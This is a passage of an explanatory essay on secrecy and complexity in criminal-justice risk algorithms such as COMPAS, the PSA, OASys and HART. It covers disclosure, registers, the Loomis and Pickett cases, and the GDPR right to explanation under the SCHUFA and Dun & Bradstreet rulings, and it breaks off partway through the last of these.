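# Transparency, explanation and independent audit of black-box algorithms in criminal justice

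## Algorithms in criminal justice, and two reasons they are opaque

An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns data into a result. Courts, prisons, probation services, police forces and forensic laboratories use algorithms to estimate risk and weigh evidence. A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or cause harm. Judges and officials consult its scores when they decide on bail, sentence, prison security and parole. The person being scored often cannot find out how the score was produced. Critics call such a system a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs, but how it works is secret, too complex to follow, or both.

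### From the data to the judge

Suppose police in the United States arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He already has a pending charge, one conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence) and one missed court date from last year. A judge must decide whether to release him before trial, and on what conditions. In Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties elsewhere, the judge will have scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases.

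An assessor enters answers on nine factors, which cover the man's age, the current charge, his criminal record and his past court attendance. Each answer earns points toward three predictions. The official scoring sheet, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists the points for each answer. The calculation below shows this man's scores, omitting answers that earn him no points.

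| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

Lower scores are better. The man's lawyer can use the sheet to check the arithmetic and see which factors determined the score. Without the pending charge, the new-arrest total would drop from 7 to 4 and the scaled score from 5 to 3. If he had been 23, the scaled score would be 4.

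The official score must still come from software. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts that use the tool, bans hand scoring in its *PSA Requirements* (2022) because people make mistakes. The same rules require the report to list all nine answers and show the three results separately. A local policy table, the Release Conditions Matrix, then matches the scores to suggested conditions of release. According to the organisation's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the accused person and the lawyers on both sides should also receive the scores. The judge, who typically also has the facts of the case and the accused person's circumstances, makes the final decision. This process is unusually open, but the scoring sheet gives no rearrest rate for people who score 5, and only the judge knows how much the scores affected the decision.

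Risk assessment for sentencing in England involves more human judgement at the start. Prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023), in *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions*, describe how a probation officer fills in its twelve sections. Two cover the criminal record and the current offence. The other ten cover matters such as housing, drinking and attitudes, and there the officer has discretion to judge, for example, whether a flat is "suitable" or a man is impulsive. Software weighs the entries and places the person in a low, medium, high or very high risk band. The officer puts the result into a pre-sentence report with a recommendation, and the court decides. One defendant can be rated high risk for any reoffending, medium for violence and low for sexual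 offences, and the court has no specific guidance on how to turn those bands into a sentence.

The data entered into an algorithm can be wrong. Prisoners told the civil liberties group Statewatch, for its article *UK*, that assessors had recorded the wrong offence or an unfounded "gangs" label, and said they could not get the errors corrected. Even a full explanation of the formula would not help them unless they could also see and dispute the data entered about them.

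### The tools that recur

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial family of risk scales used by American courts and parole authorities. In the Loomis case, a Wisconsin man challenged a sentence informed by a COMPAS score he could not inspect. COMPAS is also the subject of a long dispute over racial bias. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted people in police custody in Durham, in the north of England, into low, moderate and high risk. People rated moderate risk could enter Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared those who completed it a prosecution, but people rated high risk could not. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that HART assessed 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. The force then dropped the tool, citing the resources needed to refresh the model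 and maintain ethical and legal oversight of it.

Oxford researchers used Swedish data to develop OxRec, a formula for predicting reoffending, and the Dutch probation service adopted it. The Catalan prison system uses RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, and these ratings inform decisions on leave and parole. Outside examiners have since audited both tools. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, probabilistic genotyping software calculates how much more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed than if he had not. A jury may hear that ratio as evidence of guilt.

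### How a model turns facts into a result

A points score like the PSA adds up points for each factor. The simplest scores weight every factor equally, but the PSA gives some factors more points than others.

A regression also adds up weighted facts, but a statistical procedure sets the weights to fit past cases as closely as possible. The usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression:

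log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of reoffending, each x is a fact about the person, and each b is the weight on that fact. If the weight on a pending charge were 0.7, a pending charge would multiply the odds of reoffending by about two, whatever else was true of the person. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, the calculator at the core of OASys, takes inputs such as gender, age, offence type and number of previous sanctions, and gives a percentage chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. Parts of OASys are open in this way, because NOMS, the agency that then ran prisons and probation in England and Wales, published regression results for two of its predictors in a research compendium.

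A random forest combines the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the person (is he under 25? has he been arrested in the past year?) that ends in a forecast. A computer grows each tree from a random sample of past cases and a random choice of questions, and the forest gives the forecast that the most trees reach. HART was a random forest of 509 trees that drew on 34 predictors and about 104,000 custody events, according to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending*. Together the trees held 4.2 million decision points, or about 8,000 each. A single tree of modest size is easy to read, but in a forest this large a fact has no single weight, because its effect depends on the answers that come before it in each tree.

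A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which may number from thousands to many billions, until the outputs fit the examples. The owner could print every weight, but hardly any would represent something a lawyer could name, such as a prior conviction.

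A reader can see the reasons for a result directly only in a points score or a regression, where each fact makes its own fixed contribution. Even these take patience to read when they are long, and some risk tools have over 100 inputs. A legible formula gives readers a chance to catch absurdities. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 studies of American tools, reports that the Static Risk Assessment gave people convicted of murder a lower risk score. Convicted murderers rarely appear in later arrest records, since many of them are still in prison. A reader would easily notice the minus sign beside "murder" in a published table of weights.

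### Secrecy and complexity

An algorithm can be opaque because of secrecy, when its owner will not disclose how it works, or because of complexity, when it remains hard to understand even after the owner has disclosed everything. People often use "black box" for both without distinguishing them, and so do some official definitions. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a Council on Criminal Justice guide for American agencies, defines a black box as a system whose workings are "not visible or understandable", which covers both kinds of opacity.

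COMPAS is opaque because its developer keeps the details secret. The developer has described the scale for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which a competent statistician could check in an afternoon, but treats the weights as a trade secret. HART was opaque because it was complex. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that the police could make all 4.2 million decision points public, but that understanding them fully would take "a huge amount of time and effort". One of the four worked for Durham Constabulary, so this is close to an admission by the force. An order to publish would reveal most of what is hidden in COMPAS, but would have done little to help a suspect in Durham understand HART.

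Some systems are opaque for both reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the inspectorate that oversees probation in England and Wales, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) point out that intellectual property rights can block disclosure of commercial products that are already hard to understand. They add that probation officers may then have to defend outputs they cannot explain. Governments can withhold information too. The British government has published much about OASys's formulas, but Hamilton and Ugwudike report that scientists outside government have never had access to the data they would need to test its accuracy. The Ministry of Justice says it withholds the data because they are personal and include ethnicity and gender.

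Most risk assessment tools in use are simple statistical formulas. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) found that AI in criminal justice "predominantly involves conventional statistical analysis, such as regression models", though some newer tools use more advanced methods, such as large sets of decision trees built one after another. Atkinson and Casagrande found no study claiming that courts use deep neural networks (those with many layers) for risk scores; their sources mentioned logistic regression most often. Their review surveys scholarly writing rather than the tools courts have bought, and it contains slips, such as crediting the PSA to the federal government. But on this point it agrees with the Justice Department, which had no obvious reason to play down the technology.

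The two kinds of opacity therefore mostly affect different systems. When a defendant cannot learn how a tool produced his risk score, the more likely reason is that its owner won't explain it or that an official never showed him the information entered. Complexity mainly affects other tools.

The label "AI" is a poor guide to which problem one faces. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say OASys is not an AI system, while Statewatch says it uses machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer derives a model from data. Both can be right, because OASys uses logistic regression, which many computer scientists count as machine learning. The Justice Department's definition of AI sets no minimum level of complexity.

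### Where neural networks and language models are in use

Neural networks have entered criminal justice mostly as tools for handling evidence and paperwork. The best count comes from a research project led by Northumbria University, which identified 70 AI tools in England and Wales in a mapping published in June 2026. Of these, 27 were live and around 34 were in trials or pilots, and commercial vendors supplied just over half. The list is probably incomplete because dozens of police forces buy their own technology.

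Facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a police database, relies on neural networks. So do large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text how to generate new text. A member of the project told Statewatch, for the August 2026 article *England and Wales*, that two-fifths of the mapped tools use generative AI, which creates new content, for at least one task. The government wants every police force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027. In probation, the transcription tool Justice Transcribe summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026, and a language model helps officers search case notes. Atkinson and Casagrande report that American courts use language models to transcribe and summarise, and that some prosecutors' offices use them to mask references to race in case documents.

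These systems can shape a case even though they don't give anyone a risk score. Evdoxia Taka, one of the mapping researchers, warned in the same article that a language model might add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong enough to charge. A defendant who knows only the final text could not spot the addition. When Hertfordshire's police tried drafting statements with one, they had to disclose every version, which made extra work for the disclosure officer and the prosecutors.

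Police also make their own risk predictions. West Yorkshire's force uses Corvus IOM Case to score how likely individuals are to reoffend. The government has promised a national register of police AI, but it expects the register to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so details could still be withheld to protect commercial interests.

Criminal justice systems currently use formulas to assess risk and neural networks to process evidence and text, but this may change. An official sentencing review in 2025 proposed AI-enabled risk assessments that would analyse behaviour patterns and compliance history. The Ministry of Justice scheduled a replacement for OASys for 2026, called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths. It will use similar statistical reoffending data, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect it to provide the infrastructure for more AI.

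### The terms, and four remedies

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its code, data, formula, error rates and use. A system is explainable if a person can be given a true and usable account of why it produced a result. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, as with the PSA in the bail example. For a complex model, engineers can offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. The explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does. Writers do not always distinguish these terms; the Council on Criminal Justice defines explainability and interpretability in almost the same way.

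In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor uses a system examines it against stated expectations. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system, process or person meets a standard.

There are four competing remedies for opacity. Governments could require owners to disclose their systems, give each affected person a right to an explanation of their own result, restrict courts and police to interpretable models, or have outsiders audit or certify the systems. Audits or certification could give defendants some protection from a bad tool even if they don't understand it. Disclosure addresses secrecy, while explanation mainly addresses complexity. Requiring interpretable models would remove complexity, but a company could still keep a simple formula secret. Auditors can sometimes test a system by its results without understanding how it works, if someone gives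 them the data.

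## The case for disclosure, and what disclosure cannot show

The argument for disclosure starts with the accused, whose lawyers can cross-examine a witness or dispute a document but have nothing to question in a number from a secret formula. Writing on behalf of a group of American computer scientists, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face" in *Response to the National Institute of Justice’s Request for Input*. They want the defendant, the defence lawyer and the judge to know what data the system used, where the data came from and how much weight each factor carried. If a vendor keeps any of that proprietary, they say, the system should play no part in pretrial detention, sentencing, parole or prison classification.

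A second argument concerns public power. Whoever writes a risk formula must decide how much weight to give a missed court date relative to a conviction, and how likely reoffending must be before a person is labelled "high risk". *Privatizing Sentencing*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a state which buys a secret tool hands these policy choices to a private developer, who is not bound by the constitutional limits on officials. In *Layered Opacity*, Winters puts much of the blame on the police forces and other agencies that buy the tools. They accept restrictive contract terms and withhold public records as far as state law allows, although as customers they could insist on better terms. He would require them to publish each tool's purpose and evaluate whether they should use it at all.

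Vendors reply that disclosure would give away their trade secrets and discourage innovation. Bliss and colleagues accept secrecy for software that recommends films, but not where the state can take away someone's liberty. They add that several companies already make money from open formulas by selling the interface, database connections and technical support. Secrecy also doesn't seem to make predictions more accurate. The PSA, whose point values are public, predicts about as well as COMPAS. Given one defendant who will be rearrested and one who won't, either tool gives the first a higher score about two times in three.

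### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

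The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person went to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools all suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

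Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing on three grounds that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. First, he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. Second, he had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described a group. Third, the tool took account of his gender. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

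The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three grounds. On accuracy, Loomis had relied on earlier cases in which judges sentenced defendants using information they had not seen. The court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers printed in it, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. On individual sentencing, the court held that a judge may consider a group-based score alongside other factors as long as the score does not determine the sentence. On gender, it reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

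The ruling is weakest on accuracy. A defendant can check his answers but not what the formula did with them. Bliss and colleagues compare this kind of access to American credit scoring, where consumers may see and correct their data but cannot question the algorithm, and they think it too little when constitutional rights are at stake. *Privatizing Sentencing* notes that the court also counted the judge's ignorance in the tool's favour, which is odd. Because the formula was secret, the court could not establish whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, as Loomis believed, or only compared each person with others of the same gender, as the state said. It approved the tool's use of gender anyway.

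Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not settle the question, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also list these limits and carry five warnings:

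- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
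- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

If Northpointe had published its weights the next day, the court could have deleted the first warning. The other four would have stood.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce. Loomis's judge mentioned the risk tools when he ruled out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this, though it is hard to see how anyone could have tested it. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

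### Access to code at trial

Some defendants have done better when software produces evidence of guilt. In New Jersey's prosecution of Corey Pickett, the state wanted to use a result from TrueAllele, Cybergenetics' probabilistic genotyping program. The defence asked for the source code, and the company objected that it was a trade secret. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the trial judge sided with the company, as courts in other states had done.

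An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains that the ruling lets an independent expert examine the code before the hearing on whether the evidence is admissible. The judges wrote that without the code, the right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised" (quoted in Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA*, 2021). They addressed the trade secret with a protective order that limits what the defence may do with the code. In the opinion published by New Jersey Courts, they reasoned that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors stealing commercial information and was not meant to hide relevant facts from the parties to a prosecution.

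The same opinion cites *State v. Chun*, a 2008 case in which New Jersey's highest court made the manufacturer of a breathalyser disclose its code for independent review. The reviewers found significant errors, which is about the best evidence there is that reading code can matter. But disclosure under a protective order helps only the defendant. It does not inform the public, which has its own claim to know how the state convicts people.

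Federal judges have tried to write a general rule, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an officer who ran a facial recognition system but does not know how it works. The proposal received two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The committee then redrafted it and decided in May 2026 not to put it forward yet, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

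Under the redraft, the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily have to produce an expert who could explain how the system reliably reached its result. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether the other side had access to the system and whether it received information comparable to what a human expert would disclose. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find it unreliable, although the note says that validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for the missing explanation.

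No such federal rule was in force in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that the states have not reached a consensus either. He would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover what an AI system told them.

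None of this would have helped Loomis, because the draft rule covers evidence at trial, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted in his case that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. So a defendant in Wisconsin has no right to see the weights behind the risk score given to his sentencing judge, even though a defendant in New Jersey can get access to the code behind a DNA ratio.

### Public registers

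A public register is meant to meet the wider claim that people should know which algorithms their government uses. The Netherlands has one that covers many public bodies. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed in February 2026, describes the formula that Dutch probation officers use when they advise prosecutors and judges. It sets out the formula's purpose and legal basis, the officer's role, and the subjects of the 13 questions, which include age, gender, previous offences, education and social environment. It also links to the developers' website and to a study that tested the tool on Dutch data.

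The most useful lines give the cut-offs for each risk level. For reoffending of any kind within two years, a probability below 30% counts as low, 30% to 49% as medium and 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, "high" begins at 30%. A lawyer who knows this can point out that her client, rated high risk for violence at 30%, has by the tool's own estimate a 70% chance of committing no violent offence in that time. Loomis's lawyer could not make this argument from a bar chart. Disclosing the cut-offs is a real gain because, in research cited by Bliss and colleagues, mock jurors given labels like "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability behind them.

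The entry is weaker elsewhere. The fields for the start date and the impact assessment are blank, though the entry later mentions that the probation service has carried out a data protection assessment. The tool is listed as "in development" but also described as in use at all the Dutch probation organisations. The entry does not give the weight of each question, so a reader who wants to recompute a score must find the weights in another source. An audit found that the service had misapplied the published formula, which the entry does not mention. In *Netherlands probation service*, its profile on the register, Reclassering Nederland describes transparency about its algorithms as important, and no doubt means it, but it also writes its own entries.

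Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template with two tiers. The first is a short summary for the public, and the second covers the model, the data, the human role in the decision and the risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but in November the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the mandate. A batch of records followed in December. The requirement does not apply to police forces, which may publish records voluntarily, and the promised national register of police AI will also have exemptions.

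A register is most useful to someone who doesn't yet know that a tool exists. A journalist can find the tool's name to use in an information request, and a defence lawyer can find out what to ask for. The register doesn't show whether the tool works, and readers have to take the agency's description largely on trust.

### A short score and a large network

How much a reader gains from full publication depends on what there is to publish. If a score adds up points from ten questions, a lawyer who has the ten weights can recalculate the total and see how each answer affected her client's score, as in the bail example.

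A neural network that takes the same ten answers and has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each would have just over a million weights, with 10 × 1,000 into the first layer, 1,000 × 1,000 between the layers and 1,000 into the output. No single weight represents the effect of a missed court date, which could raise one person's result and lower another's, depending on the other nine answers. Bliss and colleagues likewise argue that if a deep network's coefficients were published, people still would not understand how it combines its inputs, how its developers trained it or what mistakes it might make.

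Even so, publishing the million weights would be of some use, because anyone who has them can run the network. If each of the ten questions has three possible answers, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sets of answers, and an ordinary laptop could compute the result for every one. A defence expert could change one answer and see how the result changes. Testing every input is impractical when the input is a photograph of a face, because there are too many possible photographs. The expert can still test examples, but can't be sure of having tested the ones that matter.

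Even a readable scoring sheet doesn't show how often people with a given score are rearrested. The PSA uses the same points everywhere, yet Bliss and colleagues report that among released defendants with the top score of 6, San Francisco's rearrest rate is double that of Kentucky or Kansas. Finding that difference requires records of what happened to people after their release.

### Code, proof and the "transparency illusion"

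*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, makes the best-known case against relying on source code. It argues that disclosing code is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. Disclosure is insufficient because most people can't read code, and even experts can't always tell from reading it how a program will behave. If a system learns from data, its behaviour may depend mostly on that data. A published program also proves little unless people can confirm that the agency ran that exact version in the case at hand.

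They used cryptography to show that disclosure is unnecessary. Before making any decisions, an agency would publish a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which fixes its decision rule without revealing it. With each decision it would issue a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify mathematically that the committed rule produced this result from these inputs, without seeing the rule. The agency could not then secretly switch rules or make an exception for someone it disliked. A court could still order it to reveal the rule later.

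This method guarantees consistency, which Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity. Loomis wanted to know whether Northpointe's formula was any good. He had never complained that the company used a special formula on him, and a bad formula applied evenly to everyone would pass the basic test. The method can also prove that a rule has particular properties if somebody specifies them in advance, so in principle it might have settled the argument over gender while keeping the weights secret.

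Bliss and colleagues agree that publishing source code is "neither sufficient nor necessary", but they insist that the defendant should see the mathematics. If the mathematics is clear and outsiders can reproduce the results, they think the particular software hardly matters. The disagreement is over whether the state owes a defendant the rule itself or an assurance that it followed a fixed rule. For a prison sentence, it seems to owe the rule itself, since a person cannot argue against a rule he has never seen. The breathalyser case also suggests some caution about dismissing code, because the software may not do what its maker describes.

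Other critics doubt that publication leads to accountability. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply here. Disclosure changes nothing if no one has the power to act on it. An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of detail, and publishing the 4.2 million decision points of Durham's HART would have hidden them even if no one intended it. People can also see the parts of a system without understanding it. And systems change, so an accurate description can be wrong within months.

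In 2006 David Heald, a scholar of public accounting, drew a more general distinction between nominal transparency, the amount of information an organisation releases, and effective transparency, which exists only if somebody can understand and use that information. When nominal transparency grows but effective transparency doesn't, the result is what he called a "transparency illusion", which is similar to Edwards and Veale's transparency fallacy. The Loomis warnings fit this description fairly well. A Wisconsin judge learns from them that studies have questioned the score's fairness and that its workings are undisclosed, but not how much to discount it.

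Heald's distinction is also a reason to consider carefully who disclosure is for. Most defendants will never read a table of weights or a program's code. To use what is disclosed, they need a lawyer with enough time and an expert with access to the program, as Pickett had.

### Would disclosure invite gaming?

Officials sometimes object that people who know the rules will adjust their behavior to get a favorable result. The worry is reasonable for tax audits or airport screening, where someone who learns what triggers an inspection can avoid it and keep cheating or smuggling.

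Disclosure would give defendants little opportunity to game sentencing and parole tools, because these rely heavily on facts that a person cannot change after arrest, such as age and past convictions. Northpointe's guide, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cites, describes COMPAS risk scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors like substance abuse and criminal associates. A defendant could lower his future PSA score by appearing in court and avoiding new convictions, but that would not be an abuse of the tool. Open publication does not seem to have ruined the PSA either, since it predicts about as well as COMPAS, which is secret.

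The objection is stronger when a tool relies on interviews. Someone who knows that admitting to drinking adds points has a reason to lie. But a prisoner facing parole can already guess that it's better not to mention drinking, and an assessor can check many answers against records. Assessors can also game a tool by slightly adjusting answers until the person falls in the risk band they had in mind. They already know the questions, and if the weights are secret, the defence will find it harder to notice which adjusted answer changed the result.

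## The case for a legal right to an explanation

Disclosure mostly helps people who have a lawyer and an expert to interpret it. A right to an explanation would shift the work of interpretation to whoever uses the tool. A prison that relied on a risk score would have to tell each prisoner, in terms he could follow, why he got his score.

### Why people want reasons

The most practical argument for a right to an explanation is that it helps people correct mistakes. A prisoner who learns that a mistaken gang label put him in the high-risk band knows to dispute that label, which he wouldn't if he were told only that he was "high risk". In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how an institution judges them so that they can plan ahead and hold it to account when it goes wrong. She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy".

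Another argument is that officials show respect by giving reasons, because they treat a person as able to understand a decision and respond to it. The argument applies even when the explanation changes nothing, but it offers little guidance on how much an official must explain, and a polite form letter might seem to be enough.

Having to give reasons also constrains decision-makers. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the case it decides. A judge who refuses bail because a man missed a court date is expected to refuse it to the next defendant who missed one, or to explain the difference. With risk tools, the constraint would apply even before a case is decided, since an agency that must explain every score has a motive not to buy a tool that nobody can explain.

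### The duty on judges

Judges already have a duty to explain their sentences. In England, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires a court to state its reasons in open court and in ordinary language, and American federal judges have a similar duty by statute. Officials can have such a duty too. In the *Doody* case of 1993, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary, who then set minimum terms for prisoners serving life for murder, had to tell them what term the judges had recommended and the gist of the judges' reasons. The Lords reasoned that a prisoner could not argue effectively without knowing what he had to answer.

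English and American juries are the obvious exception, because they convict people without giving reasons. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in principle, but found a violation because the accused could not tell from the trial why the jury had convicted him.

An appeal court can review a judge's stated reasons without knowing what went on in the judge's head. It asks whether the reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, and if not, it can overturn the sentence. It can do this even if, as a sceptic might object, judges are black boxes too and their stated reasons may not be what moved them, which is probably true fairly often.

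To match the explanation a judge owes a defendant, an official would have to explain both the risk score and the decision to rely on it. "The pending charge added three points" explains what raised the score, but not why a pending charge should count against someone who hasn't been convicted of it, or why the judge thought the score mattered.

### What the GDPR provides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs most uses of personal data by companies and public bodies. Its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data.

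Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people certain things when it collects their data, whether from them or from someone else. If it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and say what consequences it envisages for the person. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

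Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that safeguards for automated decisions should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the law but are not binding by themselves.

### Does the right exist?

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) said the new EU law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected this to be hard on industry, but saw it as an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that people could explain.

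Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Only Recital 71 clearly provides for the second kind of explanation, and it isn't binding. Legislators removed a right to an explanation from the binding safeguards in an earlier draft, which suggests that they did not want a binding right. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and colleagues read it as also covering only how the system works in general.

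In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) accepted that no single provision has that name, but they denied that the right was "illusory" and based it on Articles 13 to 15. They considered information meaningful if it helps a person use their other rights. For example, someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the reason for it.

The dispute was about whether "the logic involved" meant the logic of the system or of the individual result. The argument from the deleted draft is good, and Wachter and colleagues probably had the better case on the wording alone, but Selbst and Powles better explained what the provision was for.

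### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed the first half of the problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

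The German court that referred the case noticed that this argument would leave OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not count as the decision-maker, and the bank that made the decision could not explain a formula it had never seen. Loomis was in much the same position, since the judge did not know the weights the company had used to calculate his score.

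The CJEU closed the gap by reading Article 22 broadly. The article applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" covers calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, according to the German court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself the decision. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break it even if nobody has complained.

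How far this right reaches depends on how closely officials follow the score. Durham's rule excluded anyone HART rated high risk from the Checkpoint programme, which seems to give the score a determining role. The right probably does not apply when a judge reads a score alongside a case file and hears from both lawyers. Many uses fall in between, and classifying them would require data on how often officials depart from the score, which agencies rarely publish.

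### What the controller must explain

The second half came in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

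An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to produce the scores it had calculated under the same rule over a year-long period around hers, so that she could check this information.

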